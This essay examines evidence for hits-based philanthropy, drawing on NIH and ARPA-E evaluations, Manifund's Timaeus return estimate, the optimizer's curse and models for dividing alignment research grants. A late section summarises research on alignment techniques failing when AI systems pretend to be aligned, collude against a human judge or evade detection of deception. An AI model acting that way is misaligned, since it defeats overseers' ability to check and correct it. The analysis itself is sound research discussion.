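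Novelty by itself was associated with higher renewal rates, so reviewers did not simply dislike new topics. In a revised summary of the paper, Azoulay and Greenblatt report that new investigators faced a larger penalty for risk. Their data cover only grants the NIH had already funded once, and they think the penalty would look larger if the data included proposals the NIH initially rejected.

Some penalty for risky proposals may be justified, because scientists can be overconfident about their long shots. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the NIH goes too far. Among the grants it renewed, the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more often, as one would expect if reviewers held risky proposals to a higher standard. However, a few excellent grants could raise the average for the risky group even if most of the risky proposals just below the cut-off deserved to be rejected. A funder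 deciding whether to accept more risk needs to know about those borderline proposals. Azoulay (2023) suggested four randomised trials of changes to NIH review, which would give much firmer evidence than past renewals can.

The renewal figures still matter to the argument for hits-based giving, because taking risks is rewarded less reliably in science than in finance. Investors who dislike risk will buy a risky share only at a low price, which raises the buyer's average return. Scientific ideas have no such price, so a risky project may be no more valuable than a safe one. Azoulay and Greenblatt give the example of the Human Genome Project, which offered both a high chance of success and a very large benefit. A philanthropist therefore gains from tolerating risk mainly where other funders have rejected good projects for being risky. The NIH may well be such a funder, which supports Karnofsky's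 claim that philanthropists have a comparative advantage in long shots.

### Programmes that set out to fund risky research

The NIH has tried to offset its reviewers' caution with special awards for high-risk work, but Stephan and Franzoni (2023) note that these make up only a small part of its spending. It awards many more R21 grants, but they consider these too small and too short to encourage risk. Scientists often use an R21 to prepare an R01 application, so they have a strong incentive to publish quickly.

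One of the special awards, the Pioneer award, pays established scientists to pursue a new direction. An evaluation described in an NIH briefing compared 35 Pioneer awards made from 2004 to 2006 with four groups: two sets of R01 grants, one of them chosen to match the Pioneers' funding; 39 HHMI investigators; and the Pioneer finalists who did not win. This design is better than a comparison with ordinary grantees alone, because the group with equal funding helps separate the effect of the award from the effect of its money, and the losing finalists help account for the quality of the applicants. But even a perfect match would not separate the effect of tolerating failure from the effects of the freedom and prestige that come with the award.

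There are also too few awards to compare rates of rare successes reliably. Suppose ordinary grants have a 10% chance of being a hit and Pioneer awards have a 20% chance. On average, 35 ordinary grants would produce 3.5 hits and 35 Pioneer awards would produce seven. But the chance of getting exactly five hits would be 14% for the ordinary grants and 13% for the Pioneer awards, so a programme that doubled the hit rate could still look no better than ordinary funding.

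Evaluations of the NIH's other high-risk awards have similar weaknesses. In its evaluation of the Transformative Research Awards, NIH (2021) warned that small samples could make the estimated differences imprecise. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) evaluated the New Innovator awards, which go to early-career scientists, and found that winners rated their own research as more innovative than new R01 grantees rated theirs. That is weak evidence, since people who have just won an award for innovation have good reason to think of their work as innovative.

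Stephan and Franzoni doubt that funders can get much risky research without changing peer review. They cite a study of the European Research Council by Veugelers and colleagues. The council funds individual scientists across Europe and also says it wants high-risk work. The study covers which proposals the council chose, so it helps show whether the council meets that aim, but not how many more hits a bolder council would have had. Azoulay and Greenblatt caution that this line of research often treats novelty as a sign of risk, even though a new topic can be safe and an old one risky.

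The American energy agency ARPA-E offers a larger sample. Since 2009 it has funded technologies too speculative for most investors, and its programme directors can choose projects on their own judgement. ITIF (2018), a technology-policy think tank, counted an average of 0.52 patents and 2.42 publications per project and called the agency "a winning model". An earlier review, summarised in the National Academies' *ARPA-E Making Progress Toward Achieving Mission, Says New Assessment* (2017), found that a quarter of projects had attracted further funding, about half had published in peer-reviewed journals and 13% had obtained patents. These are respectable results for risky projects, but patents and publications are more common than hits, so they don't show how many large successes the agency produced. The reviewers did not compare costs with benefits, which the National Academies' *An Assessment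 of ARPA-E* (2017) called infeasible with the data then available.

When results are very uneven, leaving one company out of a study can change the assessment of a whole programme, as a dispute over ARPA-E's start-ups shows. In Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone*, the researcher Goldstein, who had studied these companies, rejected the assumption that risky projects must do worse for taxpayers. An agency spokesperson objected that the study had left out start-ups that grew from university research, such as the battery company QuantumScape. QuantumScape was about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion, nearly as much as ARPA-E has spent in total.

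The National Academies published a second evaluation of ARPA-E in August 2026. Lowry (2026), in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, reports that companies that won awards later gained more patents and more outside funding than companies that applied and lost. Grist reports totals of more than 1,400 patents and $20 billion in further funding, from about $4 billion in grants. After around 40% of grants, other companies entered the same area once a start-up had shown that the technology could work. A grant can therefore do a great deal of good through firms that the agency never funded.

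Rejected applicants are a more informative comparison than energy firms in general, since they also wanted the money and had a project to propose. But ARPA-E picks the proposals it thinks best, so its winners might have done better even without its help. The comparison also measures the effect of winning a grant rather than the effect of a funder's tolerance for failure. A very cautious agency's winners might outperform its rejected applicants just as clearly. Testing whether taking more risk leads to better results would require comparing ARPA-E with an agency that gave the same amounts to safer projects.

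The evaluation's funding and committee membership are also reasons to read its favourable verdict with some care. The National Academies (2026) disclosed that ARPA-E paid for the evaluation and that two committee members had conflicts of interest. One advised an investment firm with stakes in companies funded by ARPA-E, and the other managed staff working on ARPA-E grants. The National Academies judged that it could not find equally qualified people without such ties.

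Further funding is an imperfect sign of success. AAU (2026), an association of research universities that campaigns for ARPA-E's budget, counts more than 1,700 projects and 36 companies that investors have bought or taken public, or about one for every 47 projects. Some of these companies may still fail, and a company can fail for reasons that have little to do with its research. Natron Energy, which used an ARPA-E grant to develop sodium-ion batteries, closed in 2025 after failing to find investors for a $1.4 billion factory. Grist attributes this to falling interest in electric vehicles after Donald Trump's re-election. The evaluators asked ARPA-E to say more about what it had learned from projects that missed their goals.

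### What venture capital can show

Better data support Karnofsky's analogy with venture capital. Lewars's figures confirm that a small number of investments can account for a large part of total returns, but they do not show that an investor would earn more by choosing companies that are more likely to fail.

Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies. About two-thirds of them lose money, and the best four return exactly $10 million each. Those four bring in $40 million, well short of the $100 million invested. Whether such a fund makes a profit depends on how much more than $10 million its best companies return, and on how the thirty or so companies in the middle perform. One fund could therefore make a fortune while another with the same failure rate lost money. For the same reason, a high failure rate doesn't show whether a philanthropist's grants are succeeding overall.

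Azoulay and colleagues cite two studies that address the question more directly. Tian and Wang found that start-ups whose investors were more tolerant of failure later became more innovative. Lerner and Wulf found that corporate research laboratories whose heads had more long-term incentives produced more heavily cited patents, while short-term incentives made no difference. Both results fit the HHMI study, but they concern innovation rather than profit. Tolerant investors may also have chosen more inventive companies to begin with.

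The analogy with venture capital is weakest on measurement. A venture fund can add up what it received from every company, including those that failed, and compare the total with what it would have earned in the stock market. A foundation has no common unit like dollars for comparing a new vaccine with a change in housing law, and may not learn for decades whether a grant mattered. It can therefore copy the venture fund's tolerance of failure without having the evidence the fund uses to judge whether its strategy works.

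### Famous successes and uncounted failures

Supporters of hits-based giving most often cite historical cases as evidence. Karnofsky gives the examples of the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill, and Coefficient Giving adds the polio vaccine. The March of Dimes, an American charity, paid for Jonas Salk's polio research despite scepticism among scientists, and he produced the first effective vaccine. These cases are impressive, but nobody knows how many comparable bets failed.

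Whether high-risk bets do more good than ordinary grants depends heavily on how many bets it takes to get one success, which a history of the success may not show. Suppose one success did as much good as 1,000 ordinary grants of the same size. If donors made 100 such bets to get it, the bets together did ten times as much good as 100 ordinary grants would have done. If donors made 10,000 bets, they did only a tenth as much good as the same number of ordinary grants.

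Karnofsky answers that few prominent philanthropists had been interested in any one of these issues, but he overlooks that he chose issues in which someone had succeeded. A funder today does not know which field will produce the next Green Revolution, so the right comparison includes ambitious grants in fields where none succeeded.

An estimate of a hit's value should also account for what would have happened without the grant. If another donor would have paid for the same polio vaccine two years later, the grant deserves credit for two years of earlier protection, not for every case prevented since. Those two years could still be worth far more than the grant cost. But when several groups were close to making the same discovery, the donor's share of the benefit can be far smaller than the total.

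In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, published in early 2017, Peter Hurford tried to replace such stories with a count. He worried that a hits-based funder with poor judgement would in effect be giving at random, and might do less good than a donor who chose the best proven charity. He proposed taking the largest foundations of 1975 to 2000, adding up the good done by their biggest successes, and dividing that by their total spending. A fuller version would have compared funders who took large risks with funders who relied on evidence, by having researchers judge 40 grants without knowing which kind of funder had made them.

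Hurford offered $1,500 for the work, later raised the sum to $2,000, and found a volunteer. He gave up in August 2017 because most large foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that existed usually began after 2000. His plan had other problems, since many foundations do not try to do the most good they can, and two successful grants from each funder would provide little information about its failures. Still, he was right to try to compare the value of the hits with total spending.

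Coefficient Giving has not answered this question for its own grants, although it describes both successes and disappointments. In 2017 it began supporting David Baker's laboratory, which had struggled to attract steady funding for its plan to design proteins with machine learning. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The organisation was also the first major funder of the American movement to allow more house-building. Its grants to animal charities helped persuade more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens, which it says has improved the lives of over 250 million birds a year.

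Coefficient Giving says that many of its science projects finish without materially advancing their field, and that others stall. It does not give the proportion, so readers cannot work out how much the successes cost once the failures are included. Baker was already a leading scientist in 2017, so although the grant looks like a good one, it is not clear how much later his tools would have arrived without it.

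### Manifund's 53-fold return

Manifund, a charity that gives experts budgets to pass on to projects of their choice, has tried to quantify one of its hits. In 2023 four of these experts, called regrantors, gave about $143,000 to the researchers who founded Timaeus. Timaeus studies how structures form inside an AI system during training, hoping this will help make such systems safe. In June 2026 it announced a merger into a larger organisation called Resolution, to which Coefficient Giving granted $160 million.

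Manifund (2026) treated Timaeus as if it had been a start-up and asked what its first donors would have earned. It credited Timaeus with 20% of the grant to Resolution and compared this with everything Timaeus had raised in 2023:

- Timaeus's share of the 2026 grant: 20% × $160 million = $32 million
- Return on donations made in 2023: $32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53
- Value of Manifund's $143,000: $143,000 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million

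By this estimate, a single grant was worth more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for all its regrants. Manifund called the 20% share conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. If the right share were below about 14%, however, the grant would be worth less than that budget.

The calculation overstates the return even if one accepts the comparison with a start-up. Manifund assumed that donors in each year bought the same fraction of the organisation, but when a start-up sells new shares every year, its earlier investors' stakes shrink. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself each year, the 2023 donors would have kept only 51% (0.8³) of their original stake after the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds. Their return would then be about 27-fold, and Manifund's share would be worth about $3.9 million.

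The more serious problem is that Manifund's method measures money raised rather than good done. Investors who pay a high price for a company expect to recover their money from its profits, and lose it if they are wrong. The $160 million is what a funder has agreed to spend on future research, so it is a cost. If all of that research proved worthless, the method would still show a 53-fold return. The figure would also rise if more money flowed into AI safety, as Manifund says is happening, because most surviving organisations could then raise more than they did in 2023.

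A large later grant is still some evidence of value. Coefficient Giving had three years of Timaeus's work to judge, and presumably would not have supported the merger if it thought the work was poor. But the grant reflects one funder's opinion about what the researchers will do next, and it is weak evidence of how much the first $143,000 contributed.

That contribution may have been fairly small. In Manifund's own earlier review, *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) judged that Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway. Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland said the early money let the team start months sooner and helped it win over other funders. If so, Manifund should take credit for a few months of extra research and perhaps for a somewhat better chance that Timaeus would survive. Those months may have been valuable, particularly if there is little time left to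 make AI safe, but their value has no obvious connection with a grant to Resolution three years later.

In an appeal for its next round of regrants, Manifund (2026) argued that, because giving depends on hits, a few successes are enough to show that the programme is worthwhile. This is sound if one success is worth more than the whole budget and the failures do no harm, but not if the only measure of that success is doubtful. Manifund also chose its example, Timaeus, after the event, and it was the most flattering one available. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants to 201 projects, totalling $5.1 million. It gives the amounts and often the reasons for the grants, but doesn't record how each project turned out.

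Some of the other successes Manifund describes are more persuasive because they produced things people use. It gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which makes tools for studying the inner workings of AI models. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use them. A $190,000 grant paid consultants to help write a set of questions about dangerous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge, which became a standard test for methods of removing such knowledge from AI models. Readers can at least ask how much worse off researchers would be without these tools.

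Richardson's review also discussed three grants that seemed poor fits for the programme. Together they came to $550,000, nearly four times the sum that went to Timaeus. Richardson did not call them failures, and objected mainly that the recipients were established enough to find money elsewhere or that a regrantor had funded his own organisation's project. One grant gave $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a new test of advanced AI systems, which Richardson feared might help companies make those systems more capable. If it did, Manifund would have to subtract the harm from the value of its hits.

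## Can a funder trust its estimate of a long shot?

Manifund picked out its most flattering grant after seeing the results. Before making a grant, any funder similarly compares many estimates and picks the highest. If the estimates contain errors, the highest one is probably too high.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased (right on average). Suppose three grants are each worth 10 units of good, and the funder's estimates have a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be about 10.85 on average, which is 0.85 units more than the grant is worth. With thirty such grants, the expected overestimate is about 2 units.

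The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) considered three options whose true values differ in equal steps. If each step is one standard error, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors. If each step is three standard errors, the chooser finds the best option 98% of the time and the disappointment almost vanishes. The 0.54 figure corrects the 0.22 in their original paper, which came from an error in the simulation.

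Noisy estimates make the problem worse. Suppose a well-studied grant is really worth 3 units and its estimate has a standard error of 0.5, while a speculative grant is really worth 2 and its estimate has a standard error of 3. The speculative grant will look better about 37% of the time, and when it does, its estimate will average 5 units, which is 3 too high. When the well-studied grant looks better, the funder overestimates it by only about 0.05 on average. A funder who picks the most promising of many speculative ideas is therefore especially likely to choose one because its estimate is too high.

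### Correcting an estimate

The usual remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would have expected of the grant before seeing the estimate. Karnofsky argued for this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), five years before his essay on hits. One of his examples was BeerAdvocate, a website that ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Under this rule, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars scores 4.70.

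Grants have no count of reviews, so Karnofsky used a formula that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had worked out for GiveWell. It assumes that both the true values of grants and the errors in the estimates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate is x with standard error e, then

corrected value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

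The corrected value is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, in which the more precise of the two counts for more. Suppose grants of a certain kind are worth 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A funder is comparing a speculative grant, estimated at 10 with a standard error of 3, with a well-studied grant, estimated at 3 with a standard error of 0.5:

- Speculative grant: (1 + 10/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 1.9
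- Well-studied grant: (1 + 3/0.25) ÷ (1 + 1/0.25) = 2.6

The well-studied grant is better, even though the speculative one looked more than three times as good. The funder would have had to estimate the speculative grant at 17 for the two to be equal.

Karnofsky thought many donors knew their estimates were optimistic but corrected them wrongly, by multiplying them all by a fraction such as 10%. A donor who applies a flat discount can still justify almost anything by claiming a large enough benefit. Under the formula, a larger claim can be worth less if its standard error grows with it. For example, with a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a claim of 10 units with a standard error of 10 is worth about 0.1 units, and a claim of 100 units with a standard error of 100 is worth about 0.01.

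But the result depends heavily on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation were 1.5 instead of 1, the two grants in the example would both be worth 2.8 units, and with any wider prior the speculative grant would be worth more. Karnofsky admitted that he could not say what the right prior for charities was. It is unclear, for instance, whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general. He preferred to rely on intuition, and acknowledged that this can become an excuse for believing what one wants to believe.

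### The reply from fat tails

Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of the charity Giving What We Can, replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates but that a prior need not be normally distributed. He pointed out that some health programmes save nearly as much money as they cost, so there is no clear upper limit to how much good they do per dollar.

A hits-based funder's best reply is that anyone who uses a normal prior has assumed from the start that there are no hits. In the example above, a grant really worth 10 units would be nine standard deviations better than average, which is practically impossible under that prior. A funder who thinks hits are rare but real needs a prior with a fatter tail, which gives extreme values a higher probability.

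A simple way to build such a prior is to mix two normal distributions, as *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) does for commercial experiments. Suppose 95% of grants come from the same distribution as before, and 5% come from a much wider one, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10. The average grant is still worth 1 unit.

| Grant | Estimate | Standard error | Corrected value, normal prior | Corrected value, fat-tailed prior |
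|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 10 | 3 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Well-studied | 3 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The speculative grant is now clearly better. An estimate of 10 is so unlikely for an ordinary grant that the chance that this grant is one of the unusual 5% rises to 39%. Even if only 1% of grants were unusual, the speculative grant would still be slightly better, at 2.7 units.

There is good evidence for fat tails in at least one field, online product testing. Large internet companies test proposed changes by showing them to a random group of users. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, report that a few outliers account for a large share of the gains at Microsoft's search engine Bing, and that data from Facebook and eBay also point to fat tails. A company using a prior fitted to the Bing data should heavily discount a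 modest estimated gain, which is probably luck, but take an extreme one almost at face value.

But those companies measure each change on millions of users, so their errors are close to normally distributed. A grantmaker's estimate usually depends on a chain of guesses, any of which might be wildly wrong. Suppose one in five estimates of speculative grants is a blunder with a standard error of 10 instead of 3. Even with the fat-tailed prior, the corrected value of the speculative grant falls from 4.7 to 2.5, just below that of the well-studied grant. A very high estimate is good news only if hits are more common than blunders of the same size, so it matters a great deal how accurate a funder's past predictions have been.

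### How well reviewers predict

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) examined 102,740 NIH grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20% of applications. The scores explained only about 1% of the variation in how often the resulting papers were cited. When a random grant from the more-cited half was compared with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

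An earlier study by Li and Agha, using a larger set of grants from the same data, had found that better scores were consistently associated with more citations. The results are compatible because Li and Agha included many grants with scores too poor to win funding today. Reviewers can apparently tell strong proposals from weak ones but have little ability to rank the strong ones.

Both studies cover only proposals that the NIH funded, since the others had no grants to evaluate. There is some evidence about lower-scoring proposals from 2009, when an economic stimulus law let one NIH institute fund 165 grants that had scored too low to qualify. Wang (2026) reports in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* that these grants earned about as many citations per dollar as 458 that had qualified, after adjustment for field and year, although the comparison was too imprecise to prove that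 the two groups were equal.

Wang's own study used finished papers instead of grant proposals, because ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects. He wanted to test the reasoning behind the "golden ticket", which lets one member of a panel fund a proposal that the others would turn down. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used such a rule since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has proposed trials. Wang took 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024 and asked which of them a conference with 10% more places should have accepted. Papers with the highest average scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than papers drawn at random. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than the random draw.

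This counts against funding a proposal just because one reviewer loves it, and so against part of Karnofsky's case for ignoring consensus. A hits-based funder could fairly reply, as Wang himself notes, that his study measured average citations, whereas a golden ticket is meant to find the rare paper that transforms a field. Wang also left out about 30% of the rejected papers because he could not verify their later citations. And a reviewer who uses a scarce golden ticket may know something that is not reflected in the scores.

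Reviewers of the same proposal often disagree. A common measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between proposals rather than between reviewers. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for programmes at the NSF and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. The correlation has the same role as the weight on the estimate in the formula above. If it is 0.3, the best guess at a second panel's score is only 30% as far from the average as the first panel's score.

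Reviewers seem to disagree most about the proposals that matter most to a funder looking for hits. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund about 81% of the poorer applications but only about a third of the best ones, and more expert reviewers did no better. Some of this gap is expected when few applications are good enough to fund, because a small difference in scores can then put a strong one below the funding cutoff.

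*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, found very high agreement among the reviewers of a large European fellowship scheme, even before they had discussed the proposals. Reviewers who agree can still all be wrong, and it is not obvious how other funders could reach the same level of agreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors associated with disagreement, such as differences between reviewers, had only small effects.

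### How well funders predict

Foundations can check their judgement more directly by recording forecasts and comparing them with what happens. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) does this for Open Philanthropy. Its staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants by March 2022, and had marked 743 of them true or false.

Prieto used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0. About half the predictions came true, so a reasonable baseline is to forecast 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, only modestly better. Its staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they called 60% likely happened roughly 60% of the time, but they were not very good at telling which events would happen. Prieto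 notes that they usually spent only seconds or minutes on a forecast.

The errors at the extremes are particularly relevant to long shots. Open Philanthropy's staff thought only eight events were at least 90% likely, and slightly more than half of them happened. Events they thought at most 10% likely had an average forecast of 6% but happened 12% of the time. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* reports a similar pattern across 198 forecasts. Events with an average forecast of 17% happened 25% of the time, and likely events happened slightly less often than expected. Both funders' extreme forecasts would have been more accurate if they had been closer to the middle.

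These forecasts are not good evidence that long shots succeed more often than funders think. Most were about matters such as whether a grantee would hire staff, reach a milestone or deserve a renewal, and about half of Open Philanthropy's covered two years or less. Staff usually scored their own predictions, and 487 were overdue for scoring.

Checking the forecasts also tests only part of an estimate. A funder might be right that a project has a 10% chance of success and still overestimate the value of success tenfold. That value is especially hard to check for alignment research, because it depends on how much the work reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Prieto gave no separate accuracy figure for AI grants, and no alignment funder appears to have published one since.

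### What this means for spreading money

A funder can correct its estimates for error, as it can for optimism, without becoming risk-averse. Ord made this point to Karnofsky in 2011, saying that the argument was about how to calculate expected value and was not an objection to maximising it.

The correction can, however, change how soon a funder should move on to its second choice. The funder discussed earlier had a best project that did 10 units of good per extra $1 million and a second-best that did 8. Each $1 million spent on the best project lowered its value by 1% of its starting level, so the funder should have switched after $20 million. If 10 and 8 were only estimates, each with a standard error of 3, the normal prior from the example would correct them to 1.9 and 1.7. The best project's value would then have to fall by only about 11% before the second was equally good, so the funder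 should switch after about $10.5 million.

The size of this effect depends on the prior. If the average grant did no good, the corrected values would be 1.0 and 0.8, and the funder would again switch after $20 million. With the fat-tailed prior, the corrected values are 4.7 and 2.4, because an estimate of 10 is much stronger evidence of a hit than an estimate of 8. The funder should then switch after about $49 million. A funder that believes in hits, and trusts its estimates enough to recognise one, therefore has reason to concentrate its spending more than it would using the raw estimates.

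Fat tails can still favour spreading money at an earlier stage. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) showed in *A/B Testing*, a draft paper on Bing, that a risk-neutral company facing very fat tails should run many small experiments instead of a few large ones, since even a small experiment can detect an enormous success. They thought Bing could test 20% more ideas just by no longer screening out weak-looking ones. A funder could copy this with small trial grants, but only where a trial would soon show whether the idea works.

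All these reasons for spreading money differ from simply being unsure. Suppose the two projects have corrected values of 1.9 and 1.7 units per $1 million, and that extra money does not lower either figure. Splitting $10 million equally between them would still produce one fewer expected unit than giving it all to the better one. The correction reduces the expected loss from splitting to that one unit, from the 10 implied by the raw estimates.

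## What reasons to spread alignment grants remain?

Some reasons for spreading grants are about doing more expected good. A risk-neutral funder can ignore those that are only about making the result easier to predict. For example, ten independent long shots are less likely to fail completely than one, but they do no more expected good per dollar.

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) notes three situations in which a donor who maximises expected value should still split donations between charities. Each extra dollar given to a charity may do less good than the last, or may add less to a project's chance of success. A gift to one charity may also change how much good another can do. All three can arise in alignment research, where a funder may be choosing between agendas that address the same problem.

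### Two agendas that might be dead ends

Suppose that two research agendas are substitutes, meaning that success in either would solve the problem and a second success would add nothing. Each agenda is viable with probability q. A viable agenda will work eventually if it gets enough money, while any other is a dead end. After receiving x hundred million dollars, a viable agenda has succeeded with probability

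1 − e^(−x)

This comes to 63.2% for $100 million and 86.5% for $200 million, so the second $100 million adds much less than the first. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models research similarly. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and effort brings success only if the approach is valid.

A funder has $200 million, and a solution would do 1,000 units of good. If both agendas are certain to be viable (q = 1), giving everything to one has an 86.5% chance of success. If the funder splits the money evenly, each agenda has a 36.8% chance of failing, and there is a 13.5% chance that both fail. The chance of at least one success is therefore also 86.5%, so splitting has no advantage.

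Now suppose that each agenda has only a 30% chance of being viable, independently of the other.

| Viable agendas | Probability | Chance of success, all to A | Chance of success, even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Only A | 21% | 86.5% | 63.2% |
| Only B | 21% | 0% | 63.2% |
| Neither | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | **25.9%** | **34.3%** |

Splitting lowers the chance of success by about 23 percentage points if only A is viable, and raises it by 63 points if only B is. These cases are equally likely, so splitting is better on average, raising the expected good from 259 units to 343. Even a risk-neutral funder would therefore prefer to split.

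Spreading grants helps because one agenda may be a dead end while the other is not. A second solution adds nothing, so an extra dollar matters only if the money already spent has failed to produce one. If $100 million has gone to A without success, the chance that A is viable has fallen from 30% to 13.6%. B's chance is still 30%, so the next dollar is worth more if spent on B.

An even split can do worse than giving everything to one option. If A has a 30% chance of being viable and B only 10%, an even split succeeds 24.1% of the time, compared with 25.9% for giving A everything. The best division is about $167 million to A and $33 million to B, which succeeds 26.5% of the time, only about half a percentage point more than giving A everything.

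In this model, the better agenda should receive more than the other by

ln(odds that A is viable ÷ odds that B is viable)

in hundreds of millions of dollars. The odds are 0.3/0.7 for A and 0.1/0.9 for B, so A should get about $135 million more. A funder with less than that should give A everything, provided nobody else is funding either agenda. Once A has used $135 million without success, its chance of being viable has fallen to 10%, the same as B's.

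The rule fits the argument that small donors should give to one project. It also supports Snowden's view in *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019) that the most persuasive reasons for splitting donations apply to large grantmakers and not to typical individual donors.

A funder that distrusts its own ranking should divide its money more evenly. Suppose it corrects its estimates for error, and they change from 30% for A and 10% for B to 22% and 18%. A should then get only about $25 million more than B, or roughly $113 million of the $200 million.

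### Correlated failure

Splitting helps less when the agendas are likely to fail together. In each row below, both agendas have a 30% chance of being viable, and giving everything to one succeeds 25.9% of the time.

| Relation between the agendas | Chance of success with an even split |
|---|---|
| At most one can be viable | 37.9% |
| Independent | 34.3% |
| Both depend on an assumption that is 50% likely to be true | 30.7% |
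| Both are viable or neither is | 25.9% |

In the third row, each agenda has an independent 60% chance of being viable if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false. In the last row, splitting gains nothing, because if one agenda isn't viable, neither is the other.

The top row resembles Buchak's example of two Alzheimer's research programmes that depend on opposing claims about the disease's cause. She uses it to show why a risk-averse donor would want to back both. A risk-neutral funder also has reason to back both if one treatment would be enough, because this makes it more likely that some of the money goes to the right theory.

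Correlation also affects which second agenda to choose. Suppose a funder already intends to give A half its money. A second agenda with a 30% chance of being viable adds nothing to the overall chance of success if it is viable only when A is. An agenda with only a 20% chance of being viable, independent of A, raises the overall chance to 29.2%.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine how far alignment techniques share weaknesses. They start from "defence in depth", the practice of using several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail 10% of the time, so nine of them would add no protection.

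Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as sudden jumps in AI capability, systems that pretend to be aligned, and collusion between systems. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies now train AI:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* rewards a system for answers that people rate highly.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* uses ratings from another AI system, guided by written principles.
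- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable system.

The last two have the same six weaknesses on Dung and Mai's list, and human feedback has all of them except collusion. A funder that divided its money among these three agendas would therefore be less diversified than it appeared.

By contrast, AI debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a system that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. Either could fail if a system learned to behave well in training but generalised dangerously. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour techniques that fail in different ways from the others, even if they are individually less reliable.

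The comparison is a useful start, but it can't provide the model's probabilities. Dung and Mai call it exploratory and base it on their reading of the literature. They count a condition as a weakness if a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under it, so two techniques with the same weaknesses need not always fail together. They also compare finished safeguards, whereas a funder wants to know whether research on them will succeed.

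### Agendas that need each other

Some agendas are complements, meaning each is more valuable if the other succeeds. Buchak credits Snowden with the example of one charity that helps diagnose a disease and another that helps cure it. In alignment, a method for detecting deceptive AI systems might be of limited use without a way to correct them, and a correction is hard to apply or check without such a method.

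Suppose both agendas are certain to be viable, but both must succeed before either does any good. Giving one of them all $200 million then achieves nothing. An even split has a 40% chance of success (0.632²), so it again does more expected good.

A shared assumption is an advantage when success requires both agendas, though it is a drawback when either would be enough. If each agenda has an independent 30% chance of being viable, both are viable 9% of the time, and an even split of funding succeeds 3.6% of the time. If they are always viable together, the same split succeeds 12% of the time.

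Debate and representation engineering could complement each other if an AI system posed several dangers at once. Dung and Mai think debate could expose a system that was pretending to be aligned, but two debaters might collude against the judge. Representation engineering is not vulnerable to collusion, but a system that became deceptive early in its training might evade it. Together, they might cover almost every danger on Dung and Mai's list. Dung and Mai therefore call for much more research on fitting debate into standard training, and note that nobody has yet shown it works in practice.

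Complementary agendas do not always need equal grants. Suppose both are viable, and other funders have already given $300 million to detection and $50 million to correction. If a funder then added $100 million, the chance that both succeed would be 74% if it all went to correction, 61% if it were split evenly, and 39% if it all went to detection. The funder should give all of it to correction, because correction is the bottleneck.

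### Learning while money remains

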